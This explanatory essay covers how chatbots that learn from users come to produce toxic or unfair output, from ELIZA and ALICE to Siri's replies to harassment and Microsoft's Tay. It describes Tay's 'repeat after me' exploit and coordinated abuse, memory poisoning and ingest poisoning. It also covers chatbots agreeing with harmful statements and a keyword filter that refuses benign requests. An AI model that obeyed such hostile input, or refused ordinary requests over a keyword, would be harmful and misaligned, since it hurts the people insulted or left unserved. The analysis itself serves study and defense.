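# Offensive and discriminatory output from chatbots that learn from users

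## How chatbots learn from users, and what toxicity and group unfairness mean

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, use the word only for programs that do open-ended chat, but people commonly also use it for assistants that book flights or answer questions, and large chatbots now do both. A scripted chatbot answers from rules and sentences its developers wrote in advance. A learning chatbot changes its replies in response to what its users write or how they rate it.

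Learning from users appeals to developers because users' conversations provide free examples of how people talk and hints about which answers disappointed them, but these conversations also contain abuse. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, as its standard example of a chatbot that picked up offensive language from users. Chatbots can also insult people, or serve some groups worse than others, when no user has taught them to. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of where a chatbot's replies come from.

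### Three ways to produce a reply

The oldest method is to look up a rule. ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, used rules that matched patterns in the user's words. One rule, described by Jurafsky and Martin, matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", and answers "What makes you think I ... you", filling the gap with the words between "you" and "me". A user who types "You hate me" gets the reply "What makes you think I hate you". Each rule is tied to a ranked keyword, and the program uses the highest-ranking keyword it finds, or a stock phrase such as "Please go on" if it finds none. ELIZA can repeat a user's hostile words, but Weizenbaum wrote the rest of the reply, and the rules stay the same however many hostile users it talks to.

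A second method, retrieval, returns a sentence that some human being once wrote. The program holds a collection of conversations $C$, turns the user's message $q$ and every stored line $r$ into lists of numbers, and picks the line whose numbers point most nearly in the same direction:

$$\text{response}(q,C)=\arg\max_{r\in C}\frac{q\cdot r}{|q||r|}$$

In a common variant, the program finds the stored line most similar to the user's message and returns the line that followed it in the original conversation. Such a program can repeat any insult in its collection but cannot compose a new one.

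Generation is the method of today's large chatbots. A language model computes, for every word $w$ in its vocabulary $V$, the probability that this word comes next, given the conversation and the part of the reply that already exists. It picks a word, adds it, and starts again:

$$\hat r_t=\arg\max_{w\in V}P(w\mid q,r_1\ldots r_{t-1})$$

The formula picks the most likely word each time, based on probabilities that depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Working systems usually add some randomness, so the same message can get a harmless reply one time and an offensive one the next. People can't check these replies in advance because the system generates them during the conversation.

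Xue and colleagues rate the level of bias as low for rule-based and retrieval chatbots and high for generative ones, reasoning that people can manage replies that exist in advance. For retrieval chatbots, this seems right only if someone has read the collection of replies. If the collection grows automatically from what users type, the replies still exist in advance but could have been written by anyone.

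Many systems mix the methods. Jurafsky and Martin describe Chirpy Cardinal, a university chatbot that combined hand-written scripts about films and musicians with language models, and used a ranking program to decide which component answered. Explaining an offensive line from a system like that requires knowing which component produced it.

### From one user's message to a later reply

If a user types "Old people are useless," the chatbot may learn from the sentence in several ways, depending on which ones its designers have allowed.

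**Within the conversation.** If the chatbot has a command for repeating phrases, it returns the sentence word for word. A chatbot that generates text reads the whole conversation so far before it picks each word, so the sentence becomes part of $q$ and shifts the probabilities of everything that follows, perhaps towards an objection, perhaps towards more contempt. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that models can often correct themselves when a user complains, but that without a further step this adaptation "remains confined to the current dialogue", so the next user meets an unchanged chatbot. Other people are involved only as readers, and there may be thousands of them on a public platform but none in a private chat.

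Operators use the same mechanism when they write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot reads before every conversation. A contemptuous sentence there would influence the replies to every user until the operator removed it. Users normally cannot write in the system prompt, which is one reason to treat it separately from the ways users teach a chatbot.

**Stored memory.** Some systems save text from conversations outside the model and retrieve it later. For example, an assistant that keeps notes on each user might record that someone likes jokes mocking old people, then include that note in the model's input a month later. The note affects only that user and lasts until someone deletes it. Microsoft warns of "memory poisoning", in which an outsider plants an instruction in a user's assistant and the assistant continues to treat it as the user's own preference.

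Chatbots can also share one memory across all users, so one person's messages can affect the replies that others receive. Jabberwacky, a 1988 project, and its successor Cleverbot, released in 2008, stored material from their conversations. Xue and colleagues describe them as matching new messages against this growing database to choose replies. With this design, one user could write "Old people are useless", and the chatbot could repeat it years later to another user who mentions a grandmother.

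A chatbot can learn from past conversations through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning alters the model's parameters, so the change persists until the developer retrains the model or restores an older copy. The change reaches everyone who uses the fine-tuned copy, which for a large public chatbot means all its users. It can reach fewer people if users have their own copies. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small models every night on their own work from that day. This set-up is meant for phones and laptops, where what the model learns from its owner can stay on the owner's device.

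What the model learns from the user's sentence depends on how the developer turns conversations into training examples. The simplest way, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, is to treat users' lines as examples of good conversation. The model then learns to produce sentences like "Old people are useless" in similar conversations. One such example among many thousands will probably change the model's output probabilities very little, but a campaign by many users could change them much more.

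A newer method treats the user's message as feedback on the chatbot's previous reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) starts from the observation that a model often revises its behaviour sensibly after seeing the user's follow-up. The method trains the model to behave that way without the follow-up, using raw conversations and no ratings. Suppose a chatbot drafts a speech for a colleague's retirement, and the user replies that it is too kind because old people are useless. The method would then train the chatbot to write a colder speech. Later replies may reflect the user's attitude towards old people even if they never repeat the insult.

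Li and colleagues use a more selective system, which sorts the parts of each message into requirements that any valid answer must meet, optional refinements that suit some occasions, and material the model should not learn from. A bare insult would presumably fall into the last group, but a request for a crueller speech might well count as a refinement, because the system sorts parts by whether they fit the task and does not consider decency.

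Jurafsky and Martin advise developers to reuse only conversations that are going well, but these are hard to identify. In Kongsilp's experiments, a judge decided each night which of the day's attempts the model should learn from. Over 97 two-week runs of simulated online shopping, models ended up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). In a customer-service simulation where the customer could not see whether the job was done, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. These experiments used simulated users and measured completed tasks, not insults, but the same problem applies to offensive replies. A user's approval is poor evidence that a reply should be imitated, especially since some users enjoy insults.

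A chatbot can learn from ratings of its replies. People choose the better of two replies, or click a thumb up or down, and a reward model learns to score replies by predicting these choices. Developers then train the chatbot further to make high-scoring replies more probable. Suppose the chatbot gives some users a reply that agrees that old people are useless, and gives others a reply that objects. If the users who raise the subject mostly prefer agreement, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the chatbot becomes more likely to agree with all users. The change is as lasting as any other fine-tuning. A search of the training text for offensive words could find nothing, because no user's sentence was added there for the chatbot to copy.

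Kongsilp notes that developers commonly gather preference judgments before training begins. The judges are often people hired for the purpose, and the method counts as learning from users only when users do the rating. Li and colleagues observe that a score reduces a rich comment to a coarse signal, so a thumbs down on a reply that objects to the insult looks the same whether the user disliked the principle or the preachy tone.

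A generative chatbot is first trained on a huge body of text written by people other than its users. Transcripts of real conversations are too few for this, so many developers train first on exchanges from Twitter, Reddit, Weibo and similar sites, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Harmful speech is common on such sites, and models reproduce it. A chatbot may therefore say "Old people are useless" on its first day because strangers wrote similar things on a forum years earlier. The effects of this original training are as permanent as those of fine-tuning and reach as many people. An offensive reply doesn't prove that users taught it to the chatbot. Showing that requires comparing the same chatbot before and after it learned from users, or with and without their messages in its input.

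### Toxicity and group fairness

Toxicity is language that insults, threatens, degrades or sexually harasses a person or group. Because nobody can read millions of replies, researchers and companies rely on a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. It can count offensive replies or remove offensive conversations from a chatbot's training data. Because the classifier bases its estimate on wording, it can miss contempt that is expressed politely.

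Group fairness requires a chatbot to treat comparable requests alike, whichever social group they come from or concern. There are several formulas for "alike", and they can give different results. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines unfair behavior by its impact on people, regardless of cause or intent. By this standard, a chatbot can contribute to an unfair outcome even if its developer meant well and it only copied its users.

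Toxicity and group unfairness often occur together, as when a chatbot calls old people useless and speaks warmly of the young, but either can occur alone. A chatbot that calls every user an idiot after every typing mistake, regardless of age, sex or nationality, is toxic but treats comparable requests alike. If two tenants ask how to get a deposit back, one in English and one in Tagalog, both might get courteous answers but only the English speaker a correct one. A toxicity classifier would flag neither answer, yet the Tagalog speaker loses the deposit. This case is plausible because models that learn from text in a small number of languages can do worse in others.

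### Why these failures count as ethical harms

The MIT AI Risk Repository, the most comprehensive catalogue of AI risks, is a database that combines the risk lists of other researchers, companies and governments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the current, fourth version in December 2025. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

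Domain 1 is "Discrimination & toxicity", and it has three parts:

- *Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation* (1.1) is unequal treatment of individuals or groups, often because of race, gender or another sensitive characteristic, together with unfair portrayal of them.
- *Exposure to toxic content* (1.2) covers hate speech and abuse, and goes well past toxicity in the sense above: it takes in pornography, profanity and encouragement of illegal acts.
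- *Unequal performance across groups* (1.3) is the case of the Tagalog-speaking tenant, where how well the system works depends on who is using it.

Failures of competence belong to a separate subdomain, 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", because a chatbot can cause harm even when it performs a task well. If someone asks for an insult about old people and the chatbot writes a fluent, well-aimed one, it has done what the user asked, but the reply harms the people it describes, who took no part in the conversation.

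If a developer's specification requires courtesy, an insult is a task error like any other, but an error rate doesn't capture all of the harm. The rate is an average, so ninety-nine good answers can offset one insult without making up for it to the person insulted. Nor does a high overall score help a group that receives most of the wrong answers. Unequal performance is the hard case, because each bad answer on its own is an ordinary mistake and only the pattern is unjust. Slattery and colleagues let their domains overlap, so one failure can belong under both 1.3 and 7.3.

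An earlier taxonomy, on which they draw for this domain, divides the ground more finely. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 pieces of computing research, distinguishes five types of harm:

- representational harm, which demeans a group by the way it portrays it
- allocative harm, which denies people opportunities or resources
- quality-of-service harm, where the system works worse for some people
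- interpersonal harm
- harm to society at large

"Old people are useless" is representational. The tenant's wrong answer is a quality-of-service harm that may end as an allocative one.

Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent readers would sort new cases the same way, and their repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, applies the seven domains to real events. By July 2026 it listed 219 incidents under discrimination and toxicity, behind malicious use (283) and system failures (261). A program assigned those labels, so the figures are rough.

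Chatbots that learn from users are also hard to place in the repository's other classification, which sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm and whether the cause came before or after release. When a chatbot repeats what its users taught it, the users wrote the words, the developer decided to learn from them and the model produced the reply. The best fit is a residual category, "Other", which includes risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI. Slattery and colleagues concede that dividing causes into before and after release is a simplification, because developers now release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles.

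The word "ethics" for this class of failure comes from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public record of failures in AI systems. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* has three top-level domains, Security, Ethics and Performance, so an ethics harm is harm to people's dignity or equal treatment, counted separately from task errors and security breaches. An incident can fall under more than one domain. AVID's *Schema* uses Tay as its worked example and gives it two Ethics labels, group fairness and toxicity, for the effect of its output on people. It also files Tay under Security for "ingest poisoning", the feeding of harmful material into a system that learns from it.

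## Scripted chatbots since 1966 and how their failures differ

Users can't change a scripted chatbot's rules by typing to it. If one insults somebody, it didn't learn to do so from its users, so scripted chatbots show which offences are possible without learning. ELIZA is the easiest to examine because Weizenbaum (1966) printed its whole script as an appendix to the paper *ELIZA*.

### How a script produces a reply

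Suppose a user types "Old people are useless". ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. In Weizenbaum's script "are" is a keyword and the other three words are not, so the program turns to the rules for "are":

1. It tries the pattern `(0 ARE I 0)`, in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. ELIZA changes "you" to "I" as it reads, so this pattern catches questions such as "Are you tired". The user's sentence has no "I" after "are", and the pattern fails.
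2. It tries `(0 ARE 0)`, which fits and cuts the sentence into three numbered parts: "Old people", "are" and "useless".
3. It takes the first reply template under that pattern, `DID YOU THINK THEY MIGHT NOT BE 3`, and puts the third part in place of the number. The user reads "Did you think they might not be useless".
4. It records which template it has used, so the next sentence that fits the pattern gets the next template.

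The remaining templates produce "Would you like it if they were not useless", "What if they were not useless" and "Possibly they are useless", and then the cycle restarts. A user who types the sentence four times gets three questions and then something close to agreement. Researchers now use the term "yea-sayer effect" for cases where a chatbot agrees with harmful content or fails to object to it. But ELIZA's reply doesn't reflect a view of old people, since the same rule could turn "Violets are blue" into "Possibly they are blue".

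ALICE, a chatbot that Richard Wallace started in 1995, works on the same principle at a much larger scale. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, Wallace counts more than 40,000 rules, against about 200 in ELIZA, and more than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. Each rule pairs a pattern with a template, which either gives a finished reply or rewrites the message and sends it back for another search. "Do you know who Socrates is" fits the pattern `DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS`, where the star stands for whatever comes in between. The template turns the message into "Who is Socrates", and a second rule supplies the answer. The author can therefore write one answer about Socrates and reuse it for many phrasings of the question.

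ALICE also keeps a log of messages that no specific rule matched. A human author, whom Wallace calls the botmaster, writes new replies to them, starting with the most common. With replies written this way, ALICE won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program, in 2000, 2001 and 2004.

### How a fixed script offends

Scripts can offend people their writers never had in mind. If a user types "I am gay", ELIZA changes the pronoun and verb to get "you are gay", which it inserts into four templates in turn. The first is "Is it because you are gay that you came to me", and the third is "Do you believe it normal to be gay". Someone who types "I am a nurse" gets the same questions with "a nurse" in place of "gay", and will probably just find them odd. ELIZA applies the same rule to both messages, but the result insults only the first user.

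Gaps in a script can also affect some groups more than others. Weizenbaum's script marks "mother", "father", "sister", "brother", "wife" and "children" as family words, but it has no entry for "husband". "My wife ignores me" gets the reply "Tell me more about your family". "My husband ignores me" triggers a general rule for "my", which first repeats the complaint and two turns later asks "Does that suggest anything else which belongs to you". Weizenbaum probably just forgot the word, but only women had husbands in 1966, so the omission gave them worse replies than men got when they mentioned a spouse.

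Wallace's method of writing replies for the most common messages first could have a similar effect. He found that a few messages turn up constantly and a great many turn up rarely. If a dialect or a minority's phrasing is rare among a chatbot's users, the people who use it will get more vague stock replies than others do, though Wallace didn't measure this.

Some offensive chatbot lines are written by the bot's author. *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa* (Mintz, 2007) reported that Microsoft shut down a Santa Claus chatbot for children in December 2007. Consumerist's *Microsoft Releases Dirty Santa Chatbot On Unsuspecting Children!* reprints a test chat in which a journalist typed "Eat it" and Santa answered "It's fun to talk about oral sex", adding that he wanted to chat about something else. The line looks like a clumsy attempt to change the subject, triggered by a rule so broad that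 it matched two innocent words. When the journalist then called Santa a dirty bastard, he replied "I think you're dirty bastard". The missing "a" suggests that a template copied the user's insult and directed it back at the user.

### What chatbots answered to sexual harassment

Companies that gave their voice assistants women's names and voices also had to decide how the assistants should respond to sexual abuse. In Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017), a journalist tested Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home. The assistants mostly evaded the abuse, occasionally thanked the user or flirted, and hardly ever objected.

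Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo Alexa*, extended the test to other kinds of chatbot. They had entered a competition to build a chatbot for American customers, which gave them 360,000 real conversations. By searching for keywords, they estimated that about 4% contained sexually explicit messages from the user. They condensed a sample of these into 35 prompts: questions about gender and sexuality, sexual comments, sexual insults and sexual demands. They then sent the prompts to:

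- four commercial assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google's and Cortana)
- four rule-based chatbots, including ELIZA and ALICE
- three data-driven chatbots, which retrieve or generate replies from collections of human conversation, including Cleverbot
- a generative model of their own, trained on 20,000 exchanges from Reddit after a filter had removed profanity
- six adult chatbots, built for sexual talk, as an example of what the others should avoid.

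Two annotators sorted the 689 replies and classed 40.5% as nonsensical, a group that includes silence, search results and "I don't know". Another 26.1% were negative, meaning that the chatbot refused, changed the subject, scolded the user or insulted the user back. In the remaining third, classed as positive, the chatbot played along, joked or flirted. Flirtation made up 22% of all replies, but most of it came from the adult chatbots, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to how ordinary chatbots respond.

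The commercial assistants mostly offered search results, said they didn't know or gave no answer. They tended to go along with questions about gender and to disengage as the prompts got more offensive. Siri was the exception and most often scolded users who insulted it.

The rule-based chatbots were the most varied, and they refused, deflected or scolded more often than the other types. Most of ELIZA's replies were deflections, mainly because Weizenbaum was imitating a therapist who keeps the conversation on the patient, rather than designing a response to harassment. His script already contained "We were discussing you - not me". ALICE, however, often played along with sexual comments or flirted.

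Data-driven chatbots were mostly incoherent, but their replies more often sounded flirtatious, and they sometimes returned the user's insults. The adult chatbots insulted users most. Cercas Curry and Rieser noticed that most of these insults came from bots with male personas and that many were homophobic, apparently on the assumption that the user was a man. The bots' creators probably wrote those lines, in which case the prejudice was in the script from the start.

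Cercas Curry and Rieser's own model also flirted, even though its training data had been filtered. When asked about the size of its breasts, it answered, "How about you ask me?" They conclude that biased data did not cause the problem, and that people read a sexual meaning into a reply because of what came before it. The example fits that explanation, but their filter looked for profanity and for messages similar to a list of unwanted ones. People can flirt without swearing, so some flirtatious exchanges may have survived in the training data. It is safer to conclude that removing profanity isn't enough to prevent such replies.

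The study has other limits. Both annotators were Western women of similar age, and Cercas Curry and Rieser point out that people of different ages, genders and cultures differ in what they consider harassment. More important for this comparison, a chatbot can be "data-driven" without having learned from its own users. Of the systems they name, Cleverbot did learn from its users, but they give no separate results for it. Their study therefore compares scripted replies with replies drawn from data, and does not show what further harm users can do by teaching a chatbot.

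### UNESCO's criticism and the companies' changes

*I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report on women's digital skills from UNESCO and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, discusses the assistants' replies. Its title is Siri's former answer to users who called it a bitch. UNESCO objected that a female voice that accepts abuse so meekly teaches people to tolerate the abuse of women. On this view, a polite sentence with no offensive words can still demean a group.

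Apple and Amazon both rewrote some of their assistants' lines. Apple changed Siri's reply after a journalist's investigation in 2017, according to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*, and by April 2019 Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". According to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*, Amazon said it had given Alexa a "disengagement mode" for sexually explicit questions, in which Alexa would either decline to respond or say "I'm not sure what outcome you expected".

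The change to Siri did not satisfy UNESCO, which held that the assistant was as submissive as it had been at its release in 2011. This is hard to reconcile with Cercas Curry and Rieser's finding that Siri usually scolded people who insulted it. The disagreement may partly come from how one interprets Siri's replies. The Independent's *Amazon Alexa and Siri accused of sexism* lists "Well, I never!" and "Now, now" among its other replies, and a reader could take either as a reproach or a coy joke.

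UNESCO blamed the shortage of women in the teams that build assistants, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*. Its recommendations, as summarised by New Statesman (2021), included hiring more diverse teams, no longer making assistants female by default and programming them to discourage gendered insults. The staffing explanation is plausible, but the replies alone can't confirm it, because a company might also choose a meek answer to avoid annoying customers. It is also unclear whether a firmer reply would improve anyone's behaviour. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which scolding failed to reduce abuse of animated teaching characters, and another in which it reduced hate speech on Twitter.

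### How large a share of chat errors is offensive

People who catalogue chatbot errors have mostly found conversations that make no sense. Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, collected 1,146 short conversations in Japanese between 116 people and one chatbot. Annotators marked the replies that made it difficult to continue. For 580 such replies, three annotators each picked one cause from a list of 16, which gave 1,740 judgments:

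| Where the fault lay | Judgments | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The sentence itself | 220 | 12.6% |
| Its fit with the user's last message | 889 | 51.1% |
| Its fit with the earlier conversation | 521 | 29.9% |
| Common ground or common sense | 77 | 4.4% |
| "Lack of sociality", such as insults and rudeness | 33 | 1.9% |

Incoherence in a broad sense, the first three rows, accounts for about 94% of the judgments. Social offences account for less than 2%.

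That share is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use. The participants were dialogue researchers and their collaborators, who had been asked to cooperate with the chatbot. Annotators could give each reply only one label and had to check for faults in the sentence first and social faults last, so an ungrammatical insult would count as a grammar error. A fluent insult to an absent group might not interrupt the conversation, so nobody would have looked for its cause. The annotators also often disagreed about the exact cause (Fleiss' kappa 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The chatbot built sentences from material gathered automatically from the web, so the figures don't describe a purely scripted program.

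*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) lists 17 kinds of error and explicitly puts hate speech under "lack of sociality". In its example, a user mentions a trip to a country and the chatbot replies that the people there are foolish. Expert annotators agreed with each other much more when using this list than when using the 2015 one (0.57 against 0.19 on the same conversations). An insult to a nation still counts as one error, the same as an ignored greeting.

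### Scripted and learning chatbots compared

| | Scripted chatbot | Learning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the words? | The author, apart from words copied from the user's message | Possibly earlier users, or strangers whose text the developer collected |
| Does the same input give the same output? | Yes, or one of a fixed set of replies | Not reliably, since the set of possible replies can change |
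| Does behaviour change after release? | Only when someone edits the script | Yes, because of users' messages or ratings |
| Can people list the faults beforehand? | They can list the templates, but not everything users might put into them | No, they can only test a sample |
| How do developers repair a fault? | They delete or rewrite a line | They remove stored text, retrain, filter replies or restore an older copy |

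The contrast in the first row makes it easier to assign responsibility for a scripted chatbot's output. Microsoft was responsible for Santa's remark about oral sex, whoever drafted it. The journalist used the phrase "dirty bastard" first, but a rule in the program sent it back. After a chatbot has trained on thousands of conversations, it may be impossible to trace a sentence to any one of them.

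A chatbot can vary its replies without learning. ELIZA can answer "Old people are useless" in four ways, all of which were in its script before the conversation began. A chatbot that retrieves lines from a growing store of conversations might give the same answer all day and a different one next month, because somebody has since typed a closer match.

Weizenbaum regarded a fixed script as a limitation. ELIZA already let users edit its script from the keyboard, and he hoped for a successor that would talk with many people and "learn something from each of them". Wallace was more suspicious of this kind of learning. He compared a chatbot that learns without supervision to a child sent out to learn language on the street, and warned that many users try to sabotage a bot with false information. In 2016, Tay's users did something similar with abusive messages.

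Reading a chatbot's script before release helps prevent offensive output, but reviewers have to try each template with the names of groups and with slurs. ELIZA's template "Do you believe it normal to be" might look harmless to someone who imagines it ending in "a nurse". One person could read all of ELIZA's templates, but ALICE has 40,000 rules, some of which call other rules, so checking them this way takes a great deal of work.

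Repairs to a script are precise and can be quick. After the Santa story broke, Microsoft removed language from the program's "automated script" (statement to CBS News, *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List*), and Santa began to suggest another topic instead. Microsoft still shut Santa down, presumably because it could not be sure what else the script would produce. A script also gets repaired only if someone wants to repair it, and Apple could have replaced Siri's line at any time.

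### The price of a script, and mixed systems

Scripted chatbots are safer but more limited in what they can answer. ELIZA discards almost everything the user says, apart from some sentences containing "my" that it may bring up later, and it has only stock phrases for anything unfamiliar. ALICE can handle far more inputs, but only because hundreds of people worked on it, and it still gives vague replies to whatever they did not foresee. Even the commercial assistants mostly failed to give relevant answers to Cercas Curry and Rieser's prompts. A generative chatbot can at least attempt a reply to any message, so it can also produce an insult nobody has written before.

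Many chatbots fall between the two types. ALICE is a mild case, because its replies change in response to what users write, but only after a person has read the log and written new ones. A voice assistant may use a trained model to identify the user's request and then answer from a script. The model is at fault if the assistant misunderstands a speaker's accent, while the script is at fault if the assistant correctly identifies an insult and responds with thanks.

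Developers can also put a script in front of a generative model, such as a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever a message contains a certain word. If the word is "Muslim", a user who wants menu ideas for Muslim guests gets the same refusal as a user who writes something bigoted. Rewording the refusal, which may already be polite, won't help because the fault is in the rule that triggers it.

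## Tay, Zo and Lee Luda, 2016 to 2021

### XiaoIce and the plan for Tay

Microsoft already had a popular chatbot before Tay, called XiaoIce, which it released in China in 2014. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that by 2016 XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. It told jokes, recited poetry and commented on photographs of people's dogs. People turned to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, according to a New York Times report quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

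XiaoIce relied heavily on retrieval, searching a store of recorded online conversations and ranking the possible replies. Its developers assumed that most small talk involves common situations, such as a question about the weather, for which these conversations already contained good answers. They estimated that the store covered 51% of common human conversations. The head of the team wrote that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop", which suggests that new conversations were added to the store. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay stored conversations and ranked replies in the same way.

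Microsoft gave Tay the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. The company said it had built Tay from "relevant public data" and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians (quoted in Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, *Tay is you*, 2019). Tay could play games, share horoscopes and comment on selfies. Microsoft promised on its website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016).

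Microsoft expected some abuse. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that his colleagues had filtered Tay heavily, studied how diverse groups of users interacted with it and stress-tested it under various conditions.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay posted "hellooooooo world!!!" on the morning of 23 March 2016. Journalists who tried it in the first hours found it rude, confusing and funny, much like a real teenager. Users then began asking its opinions on race and politics. Within a day, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay had called the Holocaust "made up", said it supported a genocide of Mexicans and written that black people belonged in concentration camps. It also posted a sexual insult about Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already the target of a harassment campaign.

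Microsoft took Tay offline after sixteen hours. On 24 March a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in a statement to eWeek, reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In an apology on 25 March, Peter Lee wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted some tweets about drugs, and the company took it down again.

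### Tweets that users dictated and tweets that Tay composed

Some of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning, because Tay had a function that posted whatever a user told it to repeat. People typically triggered it with the words "repeat after me". Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their results and explained to one another how to do it. Neff and Nagy describe a user who got Tay to repeat the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan. The user chose every word of that tweet, but it appeared on a Microsoft account that had many more readers than most of the people dictating to it.

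Tay also composed offensive tweets itself, without users supplying the words. When someone asked the harmless question of whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", as James Vincent reported in The Verge at the time.

It is often impossible to tell which kind a famous tweet belongs to, because lists of Tay's worst moments, including the Future of Life Institute's, tend to leave out the message that prompted it. "Hitler was right" could be dictation, agreement with a user who had just written the same thing, or an answer to an innocent question. Each of these faults would need a different repair. For example, removing the repeat function would end dictation but would not prevent the tweet about Gervais.

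### Did Tay retrain itself on users' messages?

eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended by generating racially charged remarks of its own. That order makes it tempting to conclude that the dictated phrases taught Tay to compose similar ones. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and the idea that users retrained it as they talked has become the usual story. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, assume it too. They class Tay as "learning software", which changes its own program while it runs, but offer no evidence about how Tay's program worked.

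Users' abuse could have led to offensive tweets in at least four ways:

| Mechanism | What a user's abuse would do | Evidence that Tay worked this way |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat function | Tay posts the user's words once | Strong: users published instructions and results |
| Reading the current conversation | A hostile message makes a hostile reply to that user more likely | Fairly strong: Tay's replies responded to what people asked |
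| Growing store of conversations | Tay may later give the user's sentence to somebody else | Indirect: Neff and Nagy describe a store, but not whether it grew during those sixteen hours |
| Live retraining | The model's parameters change, and so do its replies to everyone | Weak: a slogan and descriptions in the press |

Microsoft never disclosed which of the last three Tay used, how soon one person's message could affect its replies to others, or whether anything screened the messages first. Dave Lee noted in *Tay*, a BBC report, that Microsoft's apology did not explain what the "vulnerability" was.

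The change in Tay's behaviour over the day doesn't show whether it learned from users, because the users changed too. As word spread, more people came to provoke Tay, and they asked it nastier questions. Even a chatbot that learned nothing would have posted more offensive tweets in its fifteenth hour than in its first. To detect learning, someone would have had to send Tay the same neutral message many times, both early and late in the day, and compare the answers. Researchers have since poisoned training data to find out how much hostile conversation corrupts a model, but their experiments can't show what happened inside Tay.

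Live retraining therefore remains possible but unproven. A growing store would explain the same events at least as well, and it would fit what Microsoft's developers wrote about XiaoIce. The AI Vulnerability Database's label for Tay, "ingest poisoning", is accurate only if one or the other took place. The evidence firmly supports only that users dictated some tweets and provoked others.

### Who was to blame

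Microsoft had reason to call the abuse coordinated, since people on 4chan and 8chan swapped methods. Neff and Nagy read the apology as an attempt to blame users. This is a little harsh, because Lee also accepted responsibility for the company's failure to foresee the abuse. But he added that Microsoft could not fully predict how people would misuse such a system "without learning from mistakes".

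Miller and colleagues reject that excuse. In 2008 they had already warned that a designer's ignorance of what a learning program will do is an ethical lapse. Ordinary software stops changing when its developers release it, so they can test it beforehand and trace later errors to the code. A program that goes on learning from the public will soon differ from the version they tested. Its developers can expect unforeseen behaviour even if they cannot predict the particular insult. Miller and colleagues think developers must therefore limit the harm before release, and they call taking Tay down afterwards "reactive, not proactive".

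This argument depends on Tay having changed as it ran. If most of the damage came through the repeat function, the argument needs revising, but the revised version is worse for Microsoft because a repeat function is perfectly predictable. It publishes a slur whenever someone dictates one, and a single tester could have found this out in a minute. Public Radio Tulsa pointed out that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Whatever filtering Lee had in mind did not cover some obvious cases.

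Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, also thought Microsoft should have known better, because the established state of the art was better. But she credited the company with owning its mistake, unlike Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency. Bryson argued that very few of the things that act are moral agents, so a bot can do something without being responsible for it, and the responsibility falls on its author.

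Miller and colleagues argue that Microsoft should at least have had people monitor Tay for the first 24 hours, and say this would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. Tay published about 93,000 tweets in total. If it posted nearly all of them in the first sixteen hours, reviewers would have had to approve almost a hundred a minute. Microsoft would have needed a large staff, or would have had to make Tay post much more slowly.

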